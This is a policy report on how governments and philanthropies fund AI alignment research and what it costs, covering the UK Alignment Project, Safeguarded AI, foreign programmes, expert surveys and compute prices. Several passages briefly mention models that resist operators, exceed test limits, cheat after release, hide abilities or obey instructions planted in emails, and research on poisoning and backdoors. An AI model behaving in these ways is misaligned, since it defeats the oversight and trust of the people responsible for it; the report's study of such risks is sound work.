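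The fund also supports work much further from the science of learning. For instance, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying what AI systems should remember or forget about their users.

There are few results so far. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026) credits the Alignment Project and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Alignment midtraining, which comes between pretraining and post-training, trains a model on extra text about how a well-behaved AI system should act. It is too early to judge the fund by its output, since even a one-year project that began in February 2026 would still be running.

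### What happened to the second round?

When the UK government announced the first awards, it said a second round would open in the summer (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). In March, the fund's website still said applications were expected to reopen then. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants.

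The institute's other grants are smaller and mostly have different aims. UK AISI's *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund that pays £50,000 to £200,000 for research on AI security and safety. The institute has also given up to £200,000 each to 20 projects on the effects of AI in society. Their subjects, listed in UK AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience*, include disinformation, workers' skills and the use of AI in court decisions.

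Irving and other members of the team that ran the fund left to start Resolution, a non-profit they announced in June 2026. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving wrote that he was leaving for family reasons and praised the institute warmly. There is no good evidence that the departures led the institute to drop the second round, though losing people who had run the first probably made a second harder to run.

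Resolution has since raised $160 million from Coefficient Giving, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. That is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project. Resolution also brought in researchers from Timaeus, a group that applies singular learning theory to alignment, and its founders call understanding deep learning "an unfinished scientific project". Some of the theoretical work that the British fund was set up to encourage may therefore continue with private money.

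A label on Granted AI's copy of the February announcement shows that Keir Starmer's government, which promised the second round, has left office. The new Chancellor, John Healey, has promised the institute an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Mint's *AI oversight* puts the institute's annual budget at about £66 million, so the new money equals nearly two years' spending. The government has apparently not said whether any of it will go to alignment grants.

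Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) quotes the Budget's reasoning: "The risks increase as AI becomes more capable and widely deployed." This is clearer about capability and risk than anything in the US plan of 2023, but it is too general, because the risk from cyberattacks has grown with capability while some everyday errors have become rarer.

### Research inside the institute

The institute has more than 100 technical staff and does much of its research itself. Irving explains that its methods depend on how developed a risk is. Companies already have safeguards against some kinds of biological misuse, so the institute tries to break them. When it began studying how to control AI systems that resist their operators, no company had defences. One group of researchers therefore simulated the defences while another attacked them.

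Some of this work also investigates why models behave as they do. For example, researchers from the institute worked on Souly and colleagues' study of poisoned training data. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, November 2026) examined what part alignment failures played in the July incident, when Anthropic's model went beyond the limits of the institute's tests, and looked for lessons that might apply to other models.

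The institute's work depends on foreign companies for access to models. In September 2026 there were reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). Access to a finished model is enough for many safety tests, but usually not for tracing how the model learned something.

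The UK's research councils also pay for academic work on generative models. One of their centres, the AI Hub in Generative Models, helped fund *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* (2026), a paper on adjusting generative models so that their outputs score well on a chosen reward. The paper also credits an institute funded by the US National Science Foundation, so listing programmes by country can obscure research that more than one country supports.

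### Safeguarded AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme, to find out whether mathematical proofs could make powerful AI safe to use even if no one fully understands it. Under the original plan, experts would write a mathematical model of the setting where the AI would work and a specification of what it must not do. The AI would then propose an action with a proof that the action meets the specification. A separate program, the gatekeeper, would check the proof before allowing the action.

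For example, an AI system might propose a schedule for a power grid and prove that the chance of an overload is at most one in a million. The gatekeeper doesn't need to know how the AI found the schedule, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. But the proof is only about the mathematical grid. The real chance of failure satisfies

$$P(\text{failure}) \le \varepsilon + P(\text{the model of the grid is wrong})$$

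where ε is the limit in the proof. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the experts left out something important, such as the effect of a heatwave on the power lines, the total limit is about one in a thousand. A proof a hundred times stronger would barely change it.

Safeguarded AI therefore avoids the question of how models learn, but makes describing the world the hard part. That tradeoff makes sense for a power grid, which engineers already describe with equations. It is less clear how the approach would work for an assistant that gives people advice, because nobody can write down exactly what counts as harm in a conversation.

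ARIA first placed the programme in a research area called Mathematics for Safe AI, but by September 2026 ARIA's *Funded projects* listed it under "Trust Everything, Everywhere", next to a newer programme called Scaling Trust. The work still relies heavily on mathematics. The teams include specialists in proving that software is correct and in category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures fit together. Others are studying how such systems would fit into society.

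### Canada and Australia

Canada planned to spend C$50 million over five years on its AI Safety Institute. The institute works with CIFAR, a research organisation that supports AI scientists across the country, and both back the Alignment Project. CIFAR committed $1 million in February and described several Canadian projects (CIFAR, 2026). Two projects in Alberta each get $165,000 for one year, with an option for a second, according to the machine intelligence institute Amii.

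Yonatan Kahn of the University of Toronto has the project closest to the science of learning. He points out that theorists often use very simple artificial data, which makes it hard to tell whether a network has learned the quantities that produced the data. He proposes to use simulated data from particle physics instead. For example, suppose a heavy particle breaks up into two very light ones with energies E₁ and E₂, which fly off at an angle φ to each other. In suitable units, its mass m is given by

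$$m^2 = 2E_1E_2(1-\cos\varphi)$$

A network given only the energies and the angle might memorise many collisions, or it might learn to calculate the mass. Whoever wrote the simulation knows the mass and can look for it inside the network.

Researchers could also test explanations of scaling laws by changing the statistics of simulated data and seeing whether the scaling exponent changes. This would help decide between Cagnetta and colleagues' theory and the softmax account.

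Linglong Kong, at the University of Alberta, is studying models that start to cheat or drift from their purpose after release. He wants to know whether developers can correct this by training a model further while it is in use, without much data. A negative result would also be useful, because it would suggest that developers need more fundamental safeguards.

Australia's AI Safety Institute joined the Alignment Project in February 2026. This lets Australia take part in a large programme without building its own system for choosing projects. The announcement doesn't say how much Australia contributed.

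### The European Union

In 2024 the European Commission offered €15 million for research on explainable and robust AI, including generative models. In the same set of funding calls, it offered over three times as much, €50 million, to make large models more capable and extend them to new kinds of data.

The European Research Council, also part of the EU, pays for longer projects that scientists propose themselves. One of its grants, for DEXIM, a project on explainable machines, helped fund *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean* (2026). Here "alignment" means similarity between the internal representations of different models. The paper examines the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that models represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve, even when one learns from pictures and another from text.

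Researchers can test whether two models represent things in similar ways by giving an image model a set of photographs and a language model their captions. For each photograph, they find the ten others that the image model represents most similarly, then do the same for its caption with the language model. If four of the ten match, the agreement for that photograph is 40%. This matters for long-term research because a finding about one model is more likely to apply to its successors if they represent things similarly.

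German federal and state governments, a French national programme and a private foundation also supported the study, and the researchers used the European supercomputer JUPITER.

### China

The National Natural Science Foundation of China funds a major research programme on explainable and generalisable AI. The programme's premise is that deep learning is unreliable in unfamiliar conditions, hard to explain and dependent on large amounts of data. The foundation wants researchers to find the basic principles behind deep learning, use them to develop better methods, and apply those methods in science. In the early 2020s, it offered about 800,000 yuan over three years for smaller projects and about 3 million yuan over four years for larger ones.

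The first aim includes three kinds of theory, which correspond to a standard way of dividing up a network's error:

$$\text{avoidable error} = \text{approximation} + \text{generalisation} + \text{optimisation}$$

Approximation theory is the study of whether any setting of a network's parameters would let it perform the task. Optimisation theory covers whether training will find such a setting, and generalisation theory covers whether success on the training data carries over to new cases. A model could fail in any of these three ways, and the remedies differ. If no setting would work, the developer needs a different network, but if a good setting exists and training can't find it, a bigger network may not help.

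The Chinese programme's research question is more precise than the one in the US plan of May 2023, because it includes whether training will find the right solution. But the programme predates ChatGPT, and its theory covers deep learning in general. A good result about how networks fit functions may do little to explain why a language model learned to deceive its users.

### Which questions does nobody fund?

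Several governments fund similar research, but the balance varies:

| Question | Main public funders |
|---|---|
| What can a model do, and do its safeguards work? | United States, United Kingdom |
| How can people control a system that tries to break its limits? | United States, United Kingdom with Canada and Australia |
| How can people explain a model's outputs? | United States, United Kingdom, European Union, China |
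| Can mathematics guarantee safe behaviour? | United States, United Kingdom |
| Why does training produce one solution and not another? | United States, China, and some Alignment Project grants |
| How do abilities and risks change together as models improve? | No dedicated programme among those above |

Science funders have generally supported more of the research on the theory of learning, while defence and security bodies concentrate on testing and control. This division fits their responsibilities, but it means the people studying why abilities appear are often separate from those studying what harm the abilities could do.

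The UK institute comes closest to working on the last question, because it repeats its tests on successive models. These tests can show that a model has become better at attacking computers, but not whether size, data or a new training method caused the improvement. To find out, researchers would have to train a series of models, changing one factor at a time, and measure what each model can do and how much harm it could cause. None of the programmes above was set up to do this, though one of the AI safety institutes in Japan, Singapore and South Korea might take it on.

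## Should governments fund this research, and what should come first?

Governments have the strongest case for funding research that companies have little reason to do or publish, such as looking for abilities that the companies' own tests miss. They have the least reason to fund research that makes training more efficient, because companies already pay for it and it can lead to dangerous abilities sooner. When the White House asked for advice on a new research plan in 2025, organisations disagreed about whether the plan should focus on risk but broadly agreed that better ways to measure how AI systems perform were needed.

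### What would companies leave undone?

The usual economic argument for funding science with taxes is that a study can be worth more than it costs overall, but not to any single company that might pay for it. Suppose a study of why AI agents obey instructions hidden in emails would cost $10 million, and its findings would save each of ten developers $3 million. Together the developers would gain $30 million, but none would pay for the study alone, and each would be better off if a rival paid and published the results. People whose emails the agents read would also benefit without paying.

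The argument is weaker when a few large companies dominate. A developer that expected to save $12 million would itself pay for the study, though it might then keep the findings secret. *Securing America's AI Future* (2025), a reply to the White House from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, recommends public funding for research that companies have no commercial reason to prioritise or publish.

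In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a Federation of American Scientists (FAS) memo, Kraprayoon (2025) accepts that companies will fix failures that lose them customers or get them sued, but identifies three kinds of work they are likely to neglect. Explaining how new abilities emerge is expensive and brings little early return. Protecting AI infrastructure from hostile states takes years and needs companies to coordinate. The third kind concerns interactions among many agents, where it may be unclear who is liable for the result.

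Even simple programs can fail in this last way. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon let software set their prices for the same biology book. One program set its price at 0.998 times the other seller's, and the other set its price at 1.27 times the first's, so both prices rose by about 27% each time the two programs updated. The higher price passed $23 million before anyone intervened. Each program did what its owner had asked, so testing either one alone would have found nothing wrong.

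The public also needs findings from people who don't sell the models. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose nearly 130 partner organisations include companies, told the White House that shareholders put developers under immense pressure to launch products quickly and that smaller companies can't always afford thorough tests. Experts in a study described by MIT Sloan put competitive pressures among the five risks most likely to cause the most severe harm over the next five years.

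A developer has to pay for extra safeguards if its model reaches a capability threshold, so it has a reason not to look too hard for hidden abilities. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Expert Survey* that companies may therefore underinvest in this search, though they note that Anthropic has published some work on it.

Governments have interests, so public funding doesn't make research neutral. The current US administration wants American AI to dominate, and it has narrowed what NIST counts as a risk. Some experts in O'Brien and colleagues' survey wanted more money for tools that monitor AI agents, but they wanted the monitoring itself to stay outside direct government control because it overlaps with surveillance.

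### Companies have the models and the money

One argument against government funding is that governments should leave this research to the companies that build frontier models. CNAS puts private AI investment in the United States at $109.1 billion in 2024, more than 150 times what the NSF spends in the field each year. The National AI Research Resource, a federal pilot that gives researchers computing power, offers only a fraction of what the leading companies have. Companies also publish much of the best work. Attribution graphs and the Jacobian lens both came from Anthropic, whose researchers had access to Claude's internals.

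But the $109.1 billion covers AI investment of every kind, so it shows how much companies could spend on understanding their models, not how much they do. Their published research is a better guide. In 2024 Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams reviewed safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and found few or none on some subjects, including how several AI systems might fail together. The review came from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that argues for more public research, and the companies may have filled some of the gaps since.

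Business Roundtable, an association of big companies that includes some of the largest AI developers, called federally funded research "a vital part of the technology innovation cycle" in its reply. It has an interest in saying so, since its members can use results that taxpayers have paid for.

Public researchers still need access to frontier models. Kraprayoon proposed a consortium in which companies would supply models and computing power, and government-funded researchers would work on the companies' deployment problems in return. That could work well for improving reliability, but it is a worse way to get independent findings, because a company that lends its model in exchange for help has some say over which problems the researchers study.

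### Would the results arrive too late?

Kraprayoon also warned that traditional bureaucratic processes could leave federal efforts "perpetually behind the curve". The White House's research plan, for example, is apparently still unpublished. O'Brien and colleagues worked much faster, but even they had this problem. They stopped collecting answers in March 2025, and by the time they published in May, reasoning models had led to questions their survey didn't cover.

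CNAS made an interesting argument in the other direction. It recommended research that assumes rapid progress will continue, because that research is worth most if the assumption turns out to be right. Suppose there is a one in four chance of rapid progress, and a study of how agents hide their abilities would prevent $1 billion of harm in that case and $40 million otherwise. Its expected value is

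$$0.25\times 1000 + 0.75\times 40 = 280 \text{ million dollars}$$

and almost 90% of that comes from the rapid scenario.

But rapid progress also leaves the least time for research. If the study takes three years and the harm arrives in two, the $1 billion drops out of the calculation and the expected value falls to $30 million. CNAS's argument therefore supports choosing subjects that will matter later, but only if the results come soon enough to use. This gives slow funders another reason to study general mechanisms instead of auditing single models.

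### Could understanding models make them more dangerous?

Research on how models learn has often made them more capable. Hoffmann and colleagues used their scaling law to train a better model, and the DataComp-LM experiment found text that made training more efficient. By the end of 2022, Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues had used tests based partly on research into induction heads to find out why a potentially faster kind of network did worse on language, and had redesigned it accordingly.

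Forecasting new abilities ranked first in O'Brien and colleagues' survey, but one respondent feared that progress on dual-use capabilities, which people can use for good or harm, might offset the gain in safety. For example, a developer could decide how much computing power to buy using the same forecast that a regulator uses to learn when models will be able to write working cyberattacks.

The case for funding this research depends on whether it brings safeguards forward by more than it brings forward dangerous abilities. Suppose a dangerous ability is 36 months away and the safeguard against it is 42 months away, which leaves people exposed for six months. If research brings the safeguard forward by eight months and the ability by three, the exposure shrinks to one month. If it brings the safeguard forward by the same eight months but the ability by ten, the exposure grows to eight months.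 No reliable figures like these exist for any real programme.

A common reply is that public research mostly adds to safety, because companies will find ways to make models more capable anyway to earn money. This is convincing for subjects companies already work on, such as filtering training text, but there is less reason to spend public money on those. The argument fails for any discovery that companies would not otherwise have made.

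The respondent suggested supporting independent and academic researchers who work with the newest models. This would change who does the research, but anyone could still use what they published. It would be more useful to favour research that helps people test or control a model more than it helps them train one. A method for detecting planted backdoors, for example, does little to make a model more capable. But governments may not want this precaution, since the AI Action Plan treats theory partly as a route to the next breakthrough.

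### Does a focus on risk hold back useful AI?

Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that promotes the use of data and AI, objected that the 2023 plan was mainly about preventing harm. Omaar (2025) argued that making AI safer doesn't guarantee that anyone can use it or will adopt it where it is most needed, and asked the government to revise all nine of the plan's strategies accordingly. Omaar also pointed out that even France and Germany, despite Europe's reputation for caution, were reorganising public research to make their industries more competitive.

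Research on risk doesn't seem to be crowding out work on applications, which also matters because a safe system can be useless. The Genesis Mission alone, which funds the use of AI in science, is far larger than the NSF's programmes on safe learning and the theory of deep learning. Some risk research may also help adoption by increasing trust. Kraprayoon cites a poll in which only 32% of Americans said they trusted AI, although a poll can't show that better research would change their minds.

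Omaar's specific requests are closer to fundamental research than the objection suggests. One is for research on how design choices affect performance. The Veterans Health Administration was testing a tool that looks up documents to answer questions from patients with diabetes. Its developers could improve the document search, rank sources differently, filter out invented facts or flag uncertain answers, but there was little research on which of these matters most.

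In a simple experiment, researchers could switch each of four techniques on or off, giving 16 versions of the tool, and put the same questions to all 16. For each technique, they could then compare the eight versions that use it with the eight that don't. They might find that filtering out invented facts only helps when the document search is poor. But that result would cover only one tool, and researchers would need some idea of why it was true to know whether it applied to the next one.

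Omaar, whose organisation most wanted the plan to focus on something other than risk, also asked for research on training models with text that other models have written. Epoch AI estimates that developers could use up the supply of good public text between 2026 and 2032. Text written by models tends to lose rare cases. Suppose a symptom appears in 1 in 10,000 real medical records, and a model generates 10,000 new records with exactly the right frequencies. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the symptom, and in that case a model trained only on those records would have no examples of it. Mixing in real data can prevent the damage, but researchers don't fully understand how the two kinds of data interact in training.

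### What did the other organisations ask for?

The federal government said in the Federal Register (2025) that its plan would focus on its "unique role" in AI research, which organisations understood in different ways. MITRE (2025), a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, proposed seven national challenges, almost all about using AI in fields such as energy, manufacturing and medicine. MITRE said the challenges should be ones where private investment was unlikely to keep the country ahead, but its list includes drug discovery and chip design, which attract plenty of private money.

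MITRE also wanted "Federal Frontier Labs" that would train specialised models on government data and look for alternatives to the transformer. It suggested building on existing federally funded research centres, some of which MITRE runs.

Partnership on AI wanted the most continuity. It asked the government to keep all nine strategies from 2023, arguing that they had grown out of plans from administrations of both parties. It also asked the government to add work on agents, open models and the labour market, and pointed out that existing tests for language models don't adequately measure an agent's cost or reliability.

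IAPS's *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025) sets four goals: assessing models' security, reliability and capability; protecting supply chains and infrastructure; monitoring what adversaries' AI can do; and making multi-agent systems safe. When the Action Plan came out two months later, Joe O'Brien of IAPS welcomed its research on interpretability, control and robustness but wanted it to cover interactions between agents too.

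| Organisation | Main aim | Request closest to understanding models |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Data Innovation | Wider use of AI | Which design choices improve performance, and how synthetic data affects training |
| CNAS | Research that companies underfund | Interpretability, reliability and benchmarks |
| IAPS | Security and reliability | Tests of capability, and of many agents together |
| FAS (Kraprayoon's memo) | Security and reliability | How abilities emerge as models grow |
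| Partnership on AI | Continuity with the 2023 plan | Better tests of agents |
| MITRE | National challenges in using AI | Repeatable ways to check that a system works as intended |

These six are a selection from a much larger response, and not all are independent. Kraprayoon works at IAPS and helped run its survey, so the similarity between the FAS memo and the IAPS reply is little evidence of independent agreement. The memo also came out on 10 June 2025, after the call for comments closed.

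### A survey of 105 research areas

IAPS could draw on the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, who call it the first to rank such a wide range of technical research on AI reliability and security. They invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written papers in the areas covered, and 53 answered. Of the 43 who gave details about themselves, about half were academics and only one worked mainly for a government. Respondents chose broad categories that matched their expertise and rated the areas within them, so each area received only about five ratings on average.

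They rated each area from 1 to 5 by how much they agreed with two statements. The first was that solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing over $10 billion in damage. The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues called the average ratings for the two statements importance and tractability, and multiplied them to get a score out of 25. They left out 29 areas with too few ratings and ranked the other 76.

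| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Score | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, awareness of the situation and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| 4 | Monitoring agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
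| 5 | Tests of cyber capability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |
| 6 | Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 | 16 |
| 68 | Theoretical foundations of deep learning | 2.67 | 3.33 | 8.89 | 3 |
| 74 | Why networks with surplus parameters generalise | 2.00 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 3 |
| 75 | Which solutions training methods favour | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 | 3 |
| 76 | The shape of the loss and how training moves across it | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 | 3 |

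The order at the top could easily have been different. Only three people rated the importance of forecasting, and if one of them had given it a 3 instead of a 5, forecasting would have dropped to sixth. The result for hidden abilities is much firmer, because 16 people rated that area and they agreed closely.

Few people rated the bottom areas either, and the same three may have rated all four areas of deep learning theory. But these raters chose the category because they knew the subject. Experts usually have reasons to talk up their own field, so their low marks are stronger evidence than outsiders' would be. The low marks don't amount to a rejection of all theory, since theoretical foundations for evaluation came 24th, with about 15 ratings.

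The survey provides little evidence about the theory of scaling, the mechanism of in-context learning, or how training affects reasoning, which are among the 29 areas that O'Brien and colleagues left out. Those 29 also include every area of fairness, privacy and ethics, so the ranking isn't evidence against Partnership on AI's request to keep funding research on AI's social effects.

Respondents disagreed most about designing AI systems that people can formally verify, the idea behind the UK's Safeguarded AI programme. Its average importance rating was 3.92, but ratings varied so much that some respondents must have thought it vital and others nearly worthless. They also disagreed sharply about tracing features and circuits inside models. Checking whether interpretability methods work did much better, ranking 13th with fairly strong agreement.

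### What should come first?

All six organisations wanted better measurement. Omaar and MITRE wanted it mainly so that people could use AI with confidence, while IAPS and Kraprayoon also wanted early warning of dangerous abilities. Security was another common request, and the NSF has since asked for a meeting in April 2026 to identify research priorities for protecting AI systems, according to the National Academies' *Securing AI Systems* (2026).

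None of the six put the mathematical theory of training first, and the survey gives that choice some support. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a limit of $10 million and two years works against long-term research. They recommend larger programmes for areas that scored high on importance but low on tractability, such as protecting model weights and understanding how models reason. That reasoning doesn't extend to the theory of deep learning, because its importance ratings were also low, and the question about importance didn't include a budget or a deadline.

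Forecasting how abilities and risks change as models grow is probably the strongest candidate for funding first. It ranked highest in the survey, though on only a handful of ratings, and it fits the general demand for better measurement. Companies have reasons to make such forecasts for their own planning, but less reason to publish one showing that their next model will be dangerous. None of the government programmes with public details was set up for this work. The dual-use worry is more serious here than for most tests, so a funder could begin with already released models. However, the small models that are easiest to study may lack the abilities that matter most.

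## What would the research cost, and how could it be funded for the long term?

A research team can train a small language model for less than $200,000 in rented computing, while a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Universities can therefore afford many experiments on how models learn, but to study the newest models they need access that only companies can give. Sustaining the funding may be harder than raising it. Most funding schemes pay for one to five years, and the White House has asked Congress two years in a row to cut the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half.

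### The price of a training run

Training takes about six arithmetic operations, or FLOP, for each parameter and each token. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens therefore needs

$$6\times(7\times10^{9})\times(2\times10^{12}) = 8.4\times10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, converts operations into dollars with this formula:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per second}\times\text{utilisation}\times 3600}\times\text{price per chip-hour}$$

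The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, which can do at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. In practice, a chip spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or other chips. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of the maximum, the run would take about 58,000 chip-hours. A cluster of 64 chips would finish it in 38 days, and at an assumed $2 per chip-hour it would cost about $117,000.

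Two dollars an hour was a fair price to rent an H100 at the start of 2026, but it is now too low. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, cites Silicon Data figures that put H100 rental just under $2 an hour in January and close to $3 by August. On-demand rental can cost more. The cloud company Nebius raised its H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. The same run costs $175,000 at $3 an hour and about $263,000 at $4.50.

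Chips normally get cheaper to rent as they age, but H100 rents have risen. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise partly to demand from AI agents and image generators. By March 2026, half the providers SemiAnalysis asked had no H100s or H200s left to rent, even for a customer who wanted only 64. SemiAnalysis sells market data and helps AI companies find chips, so it has a commercial interest in reporting a shortage, but Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* also reports a 35% rise in H100 rents since January, citing a different data provider. A university fixes its budget when it applies for a grant, so it risks being able to rent less computing than it planned. If it budgets $1 million at $2 per chip-hour and the price rises to $3, it gets a third fewer chip-hours.

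The largest training run known to Epoch AI is Grok 4's, which xAI released in July 2025. It used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 6,000 times as many as the small model. On the same assumptions, it would cost nearly $700 million at $2 per chip-hour and over $1 billion at $3. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million chip-hours and cost $490 million, which implies that the chips ran at about 57% of their maximum speed rather than the 40% assumed here.

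All such figures are rough. For GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour each. Those ranges give a total cost of anywhere from $130 million to $1.2 billion. Newer models may have cost more than Grok 4, but their developers rarely publish training costs.

### Which questions need a frontier model?

To find out why training produces an ability, researchers have to change something and train again, which is only practical with small models. Small experiments can still be thorough. Suppose a team trains models with 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, each on 20 tokens per parameter, and repeats this with every combination of three collections of text and three random starting points. Training these 45 models would take about 64,000 chip-hours and cost about $190,000 at $3 an hour. That is only slightly more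 than the cost of the single 7-billion-parameter model, which trains on far more text for its size. The team could see when each ability forms and how much that depends on the text and the random starting point. It could also test how readily each model repeats private data or picks up a backdoor. Adding models with 16 billion parameters would quadruple the total cost, because both parameters and tokens double.

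Researchers can sometimes use an existing model instead of paying to train one. The Allen Institute for AI's first OLMo model, released in 2024, has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 2.5 trillion tokens, so it is similar in scale to the model in the first calculation. Researchers can download its published checkpoints and test them to find out when it learned to match verbs with their subjects.

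Small models can't find unknown flaws in well-protected software or work on a task for hours, so studying those abilities requires a frontier model, but it rarely requires training one. An evaluator can measure what a model can do just by using it. A researcher who wants to read its internal activations needs its parameters or a company willing to run the experiment. Checkpoints saved during training would be enough to find out when a dangerous ability appeared. The company has already paid for those, and sharing them with a few trusted researchers would cost it little, though it would add a risk of theft. Researchers would need to train another model of that size only if they wanted to learn whether different training data would have prevented the ability, and no public programme in this field could afford to do that.

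Reading the internals of a large open model costs little. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so running a million prompts of 1,000 tokens each through a model with 400 billion parameters would take about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, or roughly $1,700 if each chip rents for $3 an hour. The obstacle is memory, because the parameters fill 800 gigabytes at 16 bits each and an H100 chip holds only 80. A researcher would need more than ten chips at once, even for an experiment that lasts a minute.

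### Shared facilities

The National Deep Inference Fabric deals with the memory problem by letting many researchers share one copy of a large model. Northeastern University leads it, and the NSF gave it $9 million in 2024. A researcher can use an ordinary laptop to write an experiment, such as switching off one attention head and recording what changes. The facility runs it on the shared model and sends back the results. This only works for models whose developers publish the weights, so researchers can't use it to study the internals of Claude or GPT-6 Astra.

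The NSF launched a pilot of the broader National AI Research Resource in 2024 to give researchers and educators computing power and datasets, according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). The resource has no permanent basis in law. The CREATE AI Act would provide one. The committee passed the bill in 2024, but it did not become law, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025. The NSF has set up an operations centre to connect the contributing agencies and companies and to decide how researchers get data and tools. Ten datasets that the NSF chose for the pilot range from microbiomes to terrain maps, which suggests that many of its users apply AI to other sciences.

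The same is true of a $100 million programme that the NSF announced in August 2026. Under it, state and local governments, universities, companies and charities will form regional hubs to give researchers, students and teachers more computing power, mainly for scientific discovery with AI. A team that studies how models learn might be able to use a hub, but it would probably have to compete with chemists and biologists for computing time.

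| Facility | Who can use it | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource pilot | US researchers and educators in any field | Training small models and running open ones |
| National Deep Inference Fabric | Outside researchers who register | Experiments inside large open models |
| Allen Institute for AI's open models | Anyone | Tracing abilities back through training |
| US Energy Department supercomputers | National laboratories, and outside teams that win time in competitions | Large training runs, mostly for science and security |
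| Isambard-AI, United Kingdom | British researchers, government bodies and some companies | Training medium-sized models |
| JUPITER, Germany | European researchers and some companies | Training medium-sized models |
| Alps, Switzerland | Swiss researchers and their partners | Training and publishing open models |

Isambard-AI, in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips about as fast as the H100. If it did nothing else, it could train the 7-billion-parameter model in about 11 hours, but a training run the size of Grok 4's would take more than seven years.

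In 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters that they trained on a public supercomputer using 15 trillion tokens. Training it took about 75 times as much computation as training the 7-billion-parameter model, and would cost roughly $13 million at $3 per GPU-hour. Based on Epoch AI's estimate, Grok 4 took about 80 times as much computation as Apertus.

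The Allen Institute's newer project has $152 million from the NSF and Nvidia. Even if all of it went on chips at $3 an hour, it would pay for about 15% of a run that size. Public money can produce good models for studying learning, but not the models whose risks worry governments most. Training computation for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If that continues, a public machine that could supply 1% of the computation for a frontier run in the year it opened could supply 0.04% two years later.

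### Ways to pay

Funders have tried at least nine ways to pay for research like this. The times in the table are typical, but some schemes differ.

| Method | Who chooses the question | How long the money lasts | How it tends to fail | Real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator grant | The researcher, if reviewers approve | Three to five years | Researchers spend too long applying, and play safe | NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems |
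| Milestone contract | The funder's programme manager | One to four years, in phases | The team meets the target without answering the question | DARPA's AI Quantified |
| Standing institute | The director and the government | Until the government changes its mind | A new government changes the mission | NIST's AI centre |
| Pooled fund | A panel that serves all the backers | One round at a time | Nobody has to pay for the next round | UK's Alignment Project |
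| University–industry forum | Members and sponsors | About a year per project | Short-term needs crowd out basic questions | AI Forge |
| Focused research organisation | The founders, around one goal | About five years | The team needs a new backer just as it becomes expert | Lean FRO |
| Computing credits | The researcher, within the company's terms | Months to a few years | They expire, and don't pay salaries | Credits for the National AI Research Resource pilot |
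| Prize | The sponsor sets a goal, and entrants choose the method | Until the contest ends | Judges reward what is easy to check | Inverse Scaling Prize |
| Levy on developers | Whoever the law puts in charge | As long as the law and the industry last | Politicians divert the money, or companies gain influence over it | UK gambling levy |

A government can end an institute's research without closing the institute, even though standing institutes are supposed to provide the most continuity. The Biden administration created NIST's AI centre in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the commerce secretary restructured and renamed it in June 2025. According to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, its new tasks included serving as industry's main contact in government for testing and evaluating both American and rival countries' systems. The centre kept testing, its technical experts'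 main subject, but a researcher there could hardly have counted on spending five years on a theory of evaluation.

A focused research organisation (FRO) is a small, independent team that exists for a few years to build something too large for a university laboratory and not profitable enough for a company. Lean FRO started in 2023 with charitable money and a five-year plan to improve Lean, a proof-checking language that DARPA's AI Quantified researchers now use. Improving Lean helps thousands of mathematicians, but few of them would win a grant or a promotion for doing it.

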